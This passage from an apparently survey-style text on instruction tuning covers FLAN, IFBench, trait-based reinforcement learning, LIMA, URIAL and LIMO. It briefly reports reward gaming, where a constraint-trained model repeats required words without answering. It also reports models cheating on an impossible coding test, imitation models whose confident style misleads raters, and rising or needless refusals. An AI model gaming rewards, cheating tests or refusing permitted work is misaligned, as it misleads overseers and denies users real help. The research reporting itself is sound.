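Take RTE, which tests whether a model can judge if a conclusion follows from a passage. A test can be new in several ways:

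| What is new | Example of a test | What training may have included |
|---|---|---|
| The example | A question from RTE | Other questions from RTE |
| The dataset | RTE | SNLI, which asks for the same judgement about other sentences |
| The kind of task | RTE | Translation, summarising and other tasks, but no such judgements |
| The language | An RTE question in French | The same task in English |
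| The user | A request from a new customer | Similar requests from other customers |

A high score on new examples from a training dataset may only show that the model has learned patterns specific to that dataset, such as how its writers word false conclusions. Testing on a different dataset for the same task removes that shortcut, but the model was still trained on the task.

Google's FLAN project, described in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, held out whole kinds of task from training. To test a model on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers removed every dataset of that type from its instruction tuning. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is a similar task. They trained a separate model for each kind of task they tested, using the remaining datasets. The researchers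 acknowledge that sorting tasks into kinds is partly subjective, and a different sorting could make the same test easier or harder.

None of these definitions covers what the base model saw before instruction tuning. FLAN's base model had trained on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia, which could have included some test questions with their answers. The researchers checked for this afterwards and found no evidence that it much affected their results.

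A task held out of instruction tuning may still appear in the web text used to train the base model. A page that gives the same sentence in French and English is in effect a translation example. The task may therefore be new to the model only as an instruction. Comparing a tuned model with its own base model helps, because both saw the same web text, but instruction tuning could still make a memorised answer easier to bring out.

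### FLAN and larger collections of tasks

The FLAN researchers sorted 62 public datasets into 12 groups and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. They then fine-tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters.

With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. This result relied on some labelled data, because the prompt template was the one that did best on a separate set of labelled examples. FLAN was also built on a different base model from GPT-3. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, FLAN scored far higher than GPT-3, but FLAN's base model had already done well before instruction tuning.

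Instruction tuning improved the base model on most datasets. The main exceptions were tests in which the model finishes a sentence or paragraph. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, the instruction-tuned model, FLAN, beat its base model on only three. A base model already continues text, so an instruction adds little on such tests.

FLAN also beat zero-shot GPT-3 on all six translation tests, although its instruction tuning had included no translation. It trailed GPT-3 on most of them when GPT-3 had examples in the prompt. Evidently, leaving translation out of the tuning data doesn't have to ruin a model's ability to translate. InstructGPT's training data also contained hardly any translation, but its translation scores fell, mostly during RLHF. FLAN's data had more tasks with short, exact answers, which may have helped, but the two projects differed in too many ways to be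 sure.

To see how much the variety of training tasks matters, the researchers held out three groups of tasks and added the others to the training one at a time. The average score on the held-out tasks kept rising up to seven groups, the most they tried, though sentiment analysis added almost nothing. They added the groups in only one order, so the experiment can't show which ones helped most.

Training on many tasks was not enough by itself, because the wording of the prompts also mattered. When the researchers trained on the same data without instructions, or with only the dataset's name, the model did much worse on held-out tasks.

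Instruction tuning greatly improved performance on held-out tasks in models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but lowered it in models with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggest that learning about 40 tasks used up the small models' capacity, leaving none for new tasks.

Later projects make that explanation doubtful. In 2021, Sanh and colleagues trained T0 in a similar way, and it improved on held-out tasks even though it had only 11 billion parameters. In 2022, Chung and colleagues raised the number of tasks to 1,836 and found gains at every size of Google's PaLM model, from 8 to 540 billion parameters. The largest model gained 9.4 points on average. Most of the improvement came from the first 282 tasks, perhaps because the later ones added little variety.

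Another 2022 collection, Super-NaturalInstructions, contained 1,616 tasks of 76 types. Scores on held-out tasks kept rising as its developers added training tasks, but using more than about 64 examples of each task hardly helped. The variety of training tasks therefore seems to matter more for transfer than the number of examples of each, although adding tasks brings diminishing returns.

### From public datasets to users' requests

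Held-out public datasets look much like the training datasets, but users often ask for something quite different. In the comparison by Ouyang and colleagues described earlier, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN data 78 percent of the time, and to GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 data 79 percent of the time. The FLAN and T0 versions did better than plain GPT-3, but only about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt.

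OpenAI offers two explanations. Public datasets focus on tasks that software can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18 percent of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. It is also hard to build public datasets with inputs as varied as those from real users.

Neither explanation involves human preferences, and RLHF accounts for only part of the gap. The FLAN version won only about 30 percent of comparisons even against the SFT model, which was trained on far fewer examples, and the T0 version won about 27 percent.

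The comparison favoured InstructGPT, however, because its training and test prompts both came mainly from people trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Ouyang and colleagues split the prompts by customer, so nobody contributed to both sets, but new customers still tend to ask for the same sorts of thing. The whole style of request was new to the FLAN and T0 versions, which made the comparison a much harder test of transfer for them.

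Each model did best on tests that resembled its own training. The result reversed on the held-out tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, where an 11-billion-parameter model trained on that collection scored more than 9 points higher than InstructGPT.

OpenAI partly addressed the objection by also testing the models on prompts that customers had sent to the ordinary GPT-3 models. These prompts were written to suit GPT-3, and most were not phrased as instructions. Raters' preferences for InstructGPT over GPT-3 hardly changed, although the PPO-ptx models did slightly worse at the larger sizes. This is better evidence that InstructGPT's advantage extends beyond prompts written for it, but the prompts still came from OpenAI's customers.

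The evidence on other languages and code is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT could summarise code and answer questions about it, and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could also do these things, but needed more careful prompting. The researchers chose these examples and gave no count of successes and failures. The tasks also appeared in training, though rarely. If 4 percent of the demonstrations were not in English, that would still be about 500, and GPT-3's original training text included plenty of French and code.

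### New raters

A model trained on one group's preferences may also not suit another group. InstructGPT might have learned the tastes of the 40 or so contractors who trained it. To check, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The result fits the earlier finding that reward models predicted the choices of raters left out of their training almost as well as those of raters included in it.

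The new raters had not taken the screening test that OpenAI used to select the first group, which makes the agreement more impressive. But they came from the same two hiring companies, and they agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, slightly more than the original raters did. The experiment therefore rules out overfitting to a few individuals, but it doesn't show that people from very different backgrounds would agree, which is why Ouyang and colleagues call it preliminary. It also measures only raters' preferences, and a model could please every rater while failing at unfamiliar tasks.

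### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

Users often add constraints to a request, such as a maximum length, and raters found that InstructGPT followed these more often than GPT-3 did. The usual test of this skill today is IFEval, which has 25 types of constraint, all of which software can check. By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80 percent on it.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested whether models had learned to obey constraints in general or only these 25. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. For example, a model may have to write two statements for every question, or use a French word at regular intervals. They added the constraints to real user requests that had never been published, so no model should have seen the combinations. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and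 Qwen3-32B all scored below 50 percent.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval. Developers do prepare for it, and the report on one large model, Nemotron-4 340B, describes creating training prompts from IFEval's list of constraints. But the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores can't prove overfitting, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, such as keeping sentences in a fixed ratio, which is hard even with practice.

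Their training experiments are more informative. They wrote another 29 constraints for training and combined them with IFEval's, so the training data included IFEval's constraints but none of IFBench's. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each constraint an answer satisfied. The table compares this model with its earlier stages.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 (preferred answers) | MMLU |
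|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 65.9 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 68.7 |
| After constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 66.4 |
| With a preference reward added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | not reported |

Constraint training raised the score on new constraints by 19 points, so the skill transfers. But the model failed more than half of the new constraints while following over 90 percent of the familiar ones. DPO on general preferences had also improved results on both kinds of constraint, though it added less than 5 points on IFBench.

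Variety in training helped here, as it had with FLAN. Models did better on both tests when each training prompt combined several constraints, even five or six, although the tests never combine more than three. Models trained on a different range of numbers from the test's, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's values worked as well as training on the test's own range, and often better.

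Transfer also varied with the kind of constraint. Leaving out all training on upper and lower case, or on checkable formats, barely lowered the IFEval score. Leaving out training on length limits or required keywords lowered it more, presumably because a model can pick up case and formatting from the rest of its training more easily than it can learn to count.

Pyatkin and colleagues also compared DPO with reinforcement learning on the same prompts and constraints. When training started from the SFT model, reinforcement learning reached 85.8 percent on IFEval and DPO reached 76.9, while on IFBench they reached 28.6 and 25.2. When training started from the DPO model, the gap was 10 points on IFEval and about 1 on IFBench. Most of reinforcement learning's advantage was therefore on IFEval, whose constraints the model had practised. IFBench has only 300 prompts, which gives each score a margin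 of error of about 5 points, so the advantage there could be due to chance.

A high IFEval score is a poor guide to performance on new constraints. The best model from that comparison scored 89.7 percent on IFEval, less than 3 points below the model in the table after constraint training, but 14 points below it on IFBench. Three models trained directly from base models, with a prompt that encouraged reasoning before the answer, scored lower on IFEval than models that had first been through ordinary post-training, but up to 10 points higher on IFBench. The reasoning may have caused this, since the other models didn't use the same prompt.

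### Obeying the constraint and neglecting the request

Constraint training produced something like an alignment tax in reverse, making the model better at a test that software can score but worse at writing answers that people would like. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 12 points, while its scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning changed by less than 2.5 points. When GPT-4.1 graded how well each answer met the basic request, ignoring the constraints, it gave higher grades to the model from before constraint training.

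In one extreme case, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The answer had to include certain words and be at least 972 words long. The model kept repeating the required words and never solved the problem. Its reward depended only on meeting the constraints, so training did not discourage this.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a reward model trained on general preferences. With $V$ for the reward from the constraints and $S$ for the reward model's score, the final reward was

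$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

An answer that satisfied one constraint worth 1 point would get 2 points if the reward model scored it above 7, which was roughly the model's average score, and 0.5 if not. An answer that satisfied no constraints would get no bonus, however high the reward model scored it.

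This recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the resulting model as slightly worse at following constraints, which is fair for IFEval, but on IFBench the model kept less than a quarter of the 19-point gain. Some of the difference may come from shorter training, since this run lasted 1,100 steps and their runs typically took about 2,000. Still, these results don't support the idea that a preference reward and a constraint reward can be combined without loss.

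For later models, a high IFBench score is weaker evidence of transfer to unseen constraints, because the benchmark has been public since 2025 and Pyatkin and colleagues released their training constraints with it. *LIFT* (2026) points out that IFBench's constraints also apply only to the whole answer and don't cover what it must say. It introduces a benchmark with constraints on content and constraints that apply to only part of an answer. These are closer to what people ask for but harder to check automatically.

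### Rewarding good conduct in one field and testing it in others

Some recent work tests whether broader habits, such as honesty, also transfer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (OpenAI, June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. In one, a user writing about a treatment for Crohn's disease asks whether a trial the assistant cited really exists.

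These rewards were based on written criteria for each conversation, not on raw human preferences. In this case, a good answer had to withdraw the unsupported claim and avoid inventing new references. A person comparing two answers might well prefer the more confident one, whereas written criteria can reward the qualities that matter if their author knows what those are.

Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5 percent of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run with these conversations. They compared the resulting model with one trained on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computing. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

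In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were all about health, and the model was evaluated on 19 tests outside health. It improved on 17 of them, and its average score across all 19 rose by 11.3 points. One of the tests sets a programming task that is impossible to complete honestly, so the model can either cheat or admit failure. Its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6 to 40.0 percent, although none of the added conversations concerned code. In the opposite experiment, a model trained without any health or science conversations improved on health tests.

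The reward caused this transfer, not the new conversations alone. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, while the model with the trait rewards improved significantly on seven. Most studies of the alignment tax lack this kind of experiment, which keeps the prompts the same and changes only the reward.

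The trained model also refused more often. Its refusals rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday conversations. Refusing is sometimes the right response on such tests, so the extra refusals could have raised its scores. But on questions that both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. The average gain was only 3.6 points on the 16 tests that drew on real use of OpenAI's products, which suggests that the larger gains partly reflect the artificial style of many tests.

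Jagadeesh and colleagues found no sign of an alignment tax on the abilities they measured. Scores rose by 4.7 points on GPQA-Diamond's science questions and by 7.1 on a test of software engineering. Gains of 4.8 points in competition mathematics and 1.2 in instruction following could be due to chance. The reported margins of error cover only variation between test questions, but two training runs can also differ by chance. The tests didn't include translation or short-answer questions about a passage, where InstructGPT's scores had fallen most.

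These tests may not have been entirely new to the model. Health advice and programming seem to have little in common, but admitting that a reference is doubtful and admitting that a task is impossible both require honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their training and tests may share such underlying features, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. If they are right, the model was applying a familiar habit in a new field. That is useful, but it differs from learning a new skill, and it gives no reason to expect the same training to improve unrelated skills such as French.

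OpenAI didn't release its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien wrote their own conversations to replicate its work. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026), they trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps. The model improved on the traits in fields left out of training and on other alignment benchmarks. It also became less likely to behave badly when told to play a harmful character, as OpenAI had found with its own model.

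The results were much weaker on two other open models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, or that newer models already behave well and have less room to improve. The method could still work under either explanation. But it clearly succeeded on only one model, which came from the company that developed the method, and it is still uncertain how widely this kind of transfer occurs. Repeating the experiment with better conversations, on tests where the newer models still do badly, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

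## What supervised instruction tuning changes in a model

A base model needs very little training to answer like an assistant. A thousand written examples are enough, and training on a thousand answers without their questions works nearly as well. Better reasoning takes more data, since scores on mathematics problems keep rising long after the form of the answers has stopped changing. Much of what a new task requires was probably in the model already, which may partly explain why tuned models can do tasks they weren't trained on.

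### Two views and what they predict

In 2022, OpenAI wrote that its procedure had "a limited ability to teach the model new capabilities" compared with pretraining, the initial training on ordinary text. OpenAI inferred this from the small amount of computing and data involved and didn't test it experimentally. Some developers now use far more supervised data than OpenAI did.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) generalized the idea in *LIMA* as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, and more should add little. A good prompt should work nearly as well as training, and wrong answers in the examples should do little harm as long as their format is right.

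The opposing view is that instruction tuning can also add skills or knowledge. If so, scores should keep rising with more examples, even on tests where better formatting can't explain the gain. A tuned model should also solve problems that its base model can't solve with any prompt.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new capability. In *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, rpglover64 (2023) asked on the forum LessWrong how instruction following develops during fine-tuning. Jozdien replied that GPT-3 already had this ability, because it answers questions when the prompt marks them with "Q:" and "A:". GPT-3 then tends to repeat itself and invent further questions, which fine-tuning corrects, but Jozdien saw no difference in kind. rpglover64 was not convinced, and had proposed testing whether some prompt could make the original model produce the same answer as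 a tuned model.

### How little training is enough

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest themselves in a uniform, helpful tone. Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They liked LIMA's answer at least as well as GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, and at least as well as the answer from text-davinci-003, OpenAI's RLHF model, 65 percent of the time.

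Those comparisons involve different base models, so they can't show how much the tuning contributed. A better comparison pitted LIMA against the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. Crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA, despite its much smaller training set. The test may have favoured LIMA somewhat, because a second group of the paper's authors wrote most of the test prompts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this group had been in close contact with the first.

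Training a smaller model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the helpfulness grades that ChatGPT gave its answers, but filtering the examples for quality raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in ten test conversations from 45 to 76 percent. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model how to hold a conversation, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

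All these results measure how good an answer seems to a judge. A judge can notice when a reply ignores the request or rambles, but would notice an improvement in algebra only if the prompts required algebra and the judge checked the working.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter base models on only the answers in the LIMA dataset, leaving the instructions blank. A language model then compared their responses with those of the same base models after ordinary instruction tuning, adjusting for length. The models trained on answers alone won about 43 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean equal quality, while the untuned models won 2 to 5 percent.

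Training on answers alone can't teach a model which answer belongs to which question, so the base models must have been able to match them already. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by measuring how often a model gave a higher probability to the right answer to an instruction than to the answer to some other instruction. The Llama 2 base model did so 80 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77 percent. However, the base model gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either kind of answer.

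They also trained the models on instructions and answers from one narrow task at a time:

| Training data | Win rate, Llama 2 | Win rate, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on arithmetic problems could explain how US states got their names, although it tended to end its answers on other subjects with number signs and a final figure, as the arithmetic dataset does. A model trained on chess games answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves, which makes the start of the answer very predictable.

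The chess result may help explain why, in *Retaining by Doing*, supervised training on number puzzles ruined a Llama chat model's answers to ordinary requests, since the puzzle answers may have been just as uniform. But the puzzle answers were also about ten times as numerous, so the amount of training could be the cause instead.

A model with a win rate of 24 percent still loses about three comparisons out of four. The win rate shows that the model now tries to answer the question, but it is weak evidence of how well it does so. Llama 2 may also have seen instruction data during pretraining, which would make these results less surprising, but results were similar for OLMo, whose developers did not deliberately include any.

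### Getting the same behaviour without training

If tuning changes little, a base model's predictions should mostly agree with those of its tuned version. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used tuned models to answer 1,000 prompts, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and recorded where it ranked the token the tuned model chose. On average, the base model ranked 78 percent of these tokens first and 92 percent in its top three.

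The tokens the base model ranked lower were often words like "However", "Here" and "cannot", which set the structure of an answer or begin a refusal. It mostly ranked words that carried facts first. In one example, the base model could produce the correct answer, "Chihuahua", once it was given the opening "Thank you for asking! The". The base and tuned models also agreed more as the answer went on.

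This method gives every token equal weight, which makes it poor at detecting a gain in skill. An answer of 200 tokens contains about 16 that the base model ranks outside its top three choices, and in a calculation a single digit can decide whether the result is right. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95 percent of moves and still lose because of the other 5 percent. The method also gives the base model the tuned model's text up to each point, and on its own the base model might never have started the answer that way.

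Lin and colleagues therefore also tested whether a prompt could replace the training. Their prompt, called URIAL, has a general description of a helpful assistant and three sample answers in the style of ChatGPT, about 1,000 tokens in all. Language models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. These are the averages:

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Tuned version |
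|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

The prompt did slightly better than the training with the two stronger base models. This is close to the test rpglover64 had proposed, although it compares the quality of the answers instead of checking whether they are identical. Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18 with plainly written sample answers and no description of the assistant, so much of the improvement probably came from style. That improvement could reflect the graders' taste as well as the usefulness of the answers. The open models remained weak at mathematics and coding with or without the prompt, and Lin and colleagues say such tasks may still require training.

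Hewitt and colleagues managed without either training or sample answers. They multiplied the base model's probability for each possible next token $w$ by a second probability, which came from three hand-written rules:

$$p(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\;p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. The first rule makes the answer more likely to end as it gets longer. The second raises or lowers the probability of 15 tokens, such as "I" and "should", which the base model often used to begin a needless refusal. The third discourages repetition. If a rule gives one token a score of 2 and another a score of 0, it multiplies the odds of the first against the second by about 7.4.

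With these rules, Llama 2 won 24 percent of its comparisons against the instruction-tuned version, about as many as the best model trained on a narrow task. The rules contain no information about the question, so everything relevant in the answers came from the base model. This is strong evidence that basic instruction following needs only a simple change. The comparisons can't show whether the remaining gap, from 24 percent to an even 50 percent, reflects style or skill.

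### Learning which answers are allowed

Benchmarks avoid some of the problems with ratings, but a higher score can reflect a change of format rather than a gain in ability. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained versions of a small model with 770 million parameters on hundreds of tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested them on 119 others. Each prompt normally defines the task and gives examples. For some versions, they cut the definition down to a list of permitted answers, or removed it if the task called for free writing. For others, they used examples with the right format but wrong answers.

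Models trained with the reduced definitions scored about as well as those trained with the full ones. Training with wrong examples worked as well as training with correct ones with up to 50 training items per task, and slightly worse with 200.

On classification tasks, the untuned model gave a permitted answer 27 percent of the time and scored 13 percent. After training on one item per task, it gave a permitted answer 97 percent of the time and scored 43 percent. Picking a permitted answer at random would score 42.6 percent. Dividing each score by the share of permitted answers suggests that, when it followed the format, the untuned model was right about 47 percent of the time and the tuned model about 44 percent. The 30-point gain therefore seems to come entirely from learning the answer format. With 200 items per task, however, the score reached 52 percent, well above random guessing.

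Whether models kept to the answer format could even affect which one scored higher. T0, an earlier instruction-tuned model, scored 34 percent on these tasks, while Kung and Peng's model scored 44 percent. When software limited both models to the permitted answers, T0 scored 51 percent and Kung and Peng's model scored 47 percent.

These results seem to conflict with Google's FLAN project, where models trained without instructions did much worse on held-out tasks. But FLAN's tests gave the model no examples, while Kung and Peng kept two in each prompt when they changed the definitions, and the model could probably work out the task from those. Their experiment therefore shows that definitions add little when examples are present, a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests.

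Wrong examples in the test prompt lowered scores, so the tuned models did use what the examples contained, and the results don't show that they ignore instructions. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more varied instructions, scored 44 on free-writing tasks with full definitions and 35 with none. A model trained on varied instructions seems to rely more on what an instruction means.

### Style that hides a lack of skill

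Because style is easy to learn, a model can sound more capable than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of users. Crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of their best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitation model did so 81 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for its base model. The imitation model used an authoritative tone in 98 percent of its answers, up from 57 percent for the base model.

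The imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming. Crowdworkers' ratings had not revealed this, partly because Gudibande and colleagues left out prompts about code, which the workers could not reliably judge, and partly because checking facts takes time.

The model's scores on factual questions could have changed without any change in what it knew. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with short answers, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20. Training on broad ChatGPT conversations lowered this to 15, and training on 6,000 short questions and answers like those in the test raised it to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31. The test counts only exact matches. The conversations taught the model to write at length, while the short answers taught it the form that the test requires.

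Gudibande and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to extract knowledge it already has, and that the best way to improve an open model is to start from a better base model. Their paper therefore supports much of the superficial alignment hypothesis, though it also shows that a model can win over raters with its style without becoming more capable.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, compared ratings with accuracy directly. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's general examples and another on 1,000 examples of a specific task. GPT-4o then chose the better answer to each test question, with ties allowed:

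| Test | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | LIMA answer preferred | Task answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Two-step factual questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On arithmetic, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the less accurate model, which was usually wrong. It preferred the more accurate model on the factual questions, so ratings don't always mislead. Some of the gap in arithmetic accuracy could come from format, because the model trained on task examples learned to mark its final answer the way the dataset does. But a judge that checked the results should not have favoured the less accurate model so strongly.

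### What more examples add

Zhou and colleagues had found that more data didn't improve helpfulness grades. Raghavendra and colleagues used objective tests instead, and found that scores kept rising. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or two-step questions. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

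$$P\propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6, for instance from 20 to 32 percent. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy stops at 100 percent, but there was no sign of the early plateau that the hypothesis predicts.

GPT-4o classified the models' mistakes, which showed what was improving. Most of the improvement in format came with the first 100 examples. Errors of reasoning and calculation kept falling as the training set grew to 1,000 examples and beyond, which a better answer format can't explain.

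The gain from instruction tuning could come from an existing ability becoming more reliable, which is how Yue and colleagues explained the gains from reinforcement learning. Testing whether the ability is new would require comparing the tuned model with the best the base model can do with a good prompt and many attempts. Raghavendra and colleagues leave both possibilities open, writing that models either improve their reasoning or learn to apply it effectively.

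They also tested new knowledge, using 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. One event was that Miley Cyrus had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The harder, two-step question asked who the father of that artist is. They compared the base model with a version that had first practised two-step questions about older facts:

| Model | Before learning the events | After fine-tuning on them | With the event in the prompt |
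|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| With reasoning practice first | 27% | 55% | 71% |

The base model's score tripled after fine-tuning on the events, so supervised training can add facts that a model then uses to answer new questions. This contradicts a strict reading of the hypothesis. As described earlier, training on unfamiliar facts can also make a model less accurate about other things.

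Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that reasoning practice helps a model absorb new knowledge. The table supports this only in part. Fine-tuning on the events raised the practised model's score by 28 points and the base model's by 25, a negligible difference on a 100-question test. The practised model simply started higher. But with the event in the prompt, the practised model gained 44 points and the base model 22. Practice therefore seems to have improved the model's ability to use a fact it could read more than its ability to store one.

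### Long reasoning from 817 examples

The most striking recent case for the superficial view involves difficult mathematics, where one would least expect a few examples to be enough. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 problems with long, carefully checked solutions:

| Test | Before | After 817 examples | After 100,000 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
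| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.5 | 57.1 | 6.5 |
| MATH500 | 79.4 | 94.8 | 59.2 |
| Chinese competition mathematics | 27.3 | 75.4 | 11.2 |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 48.0 | 66.7 | 25.8 |

Scores rose even on problems in Chinese and on science questions, though the training set had no Chinese problems and did not cover science. Training on the 100,000 examples in the last column, which came from a dataset with shorter solutions, made the model worse at everything in the table.

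Ye and colleagues argue that the model had already learned the mathematics and needed only examples of how to use it in long solutions. Their best evidence is a comparison with Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size whose pretraining data included less mathematical text, and of lower quality. After training on the same 817 examples, the older model scored only 10.0 on AIME and about 60 on MATH500. If the examples had supplied the missing skill, the older model should have gained more from them.

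Another interpretation of the result is that the model learned a new skill. The solutions show how to work slowly, check each step and start again after a mistake. Some came from DeepSeek R1, a model that had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning. A model that adopts this method can solve problems it would otherwise fail. On this interpretation, the older model failed because it lacked the background to apply the method, just as a student who doesn't know algebra gains little from advice on checking equations.

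On both readings, pretraining is necessary and the examples add few mathematical facts. The readings differ on whether a habit of careful working counts as a capability. Benchmark scores can't settle that, but they do show that tuning changed more than the model's tone, since a competition answer is either right or wrong. Longer output isn't enough by itself either. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues described earlier, weaker models copied the length of good solutions but gained little accuracy.

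Selecting this small set of examples also took a lot of work. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems, used strong models to discard the easier ones, and then selected the best solutions. Their starting model had already been through ordinary post-training, so the 817 examples were enough to improve an instruction-tuned model, not to train a base model from scratch.

### Measuring the change in bytes

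Some of these disputes persist because nobody had defined "knowledge", "capability" or "format" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\ \text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

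The complexity of a task given a model is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a target level of performance on the task when it can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of extra weights. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks would need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it.

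No method can compute the exact length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that work well. Without adaptation, the base models they tested scored between 3 and 30 percent on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72 percent. Another of about 500 bytes raised the smaller Olmo 3 model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. That gain is almost as large as InstructGPT's loss in translating from French, so a very small program can make a large difference in translation scores. However, adding sample translations to InstructGPT's prompt recovered little of its loss.

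The definition also answers Raghavendra and colleagues' objection that scores keep rising with more data. A task can need little information to reach 70 percent and far more to reach 90, so the hypothesis can hold at the lower score and fail at the higher one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial.

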